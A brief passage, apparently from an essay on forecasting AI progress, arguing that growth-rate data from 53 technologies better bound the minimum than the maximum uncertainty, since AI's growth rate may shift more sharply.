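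That is a weaker assumption than a shared growth rate, but it would still fail if AI's growth rate changed more often or more sharply than those of the 53 technologies. The apparent speed-up since 2024 is a reason to think it might. The technology data are therefore better for estimating the minimum uncertainty a forecaster should allow for than the maximum.
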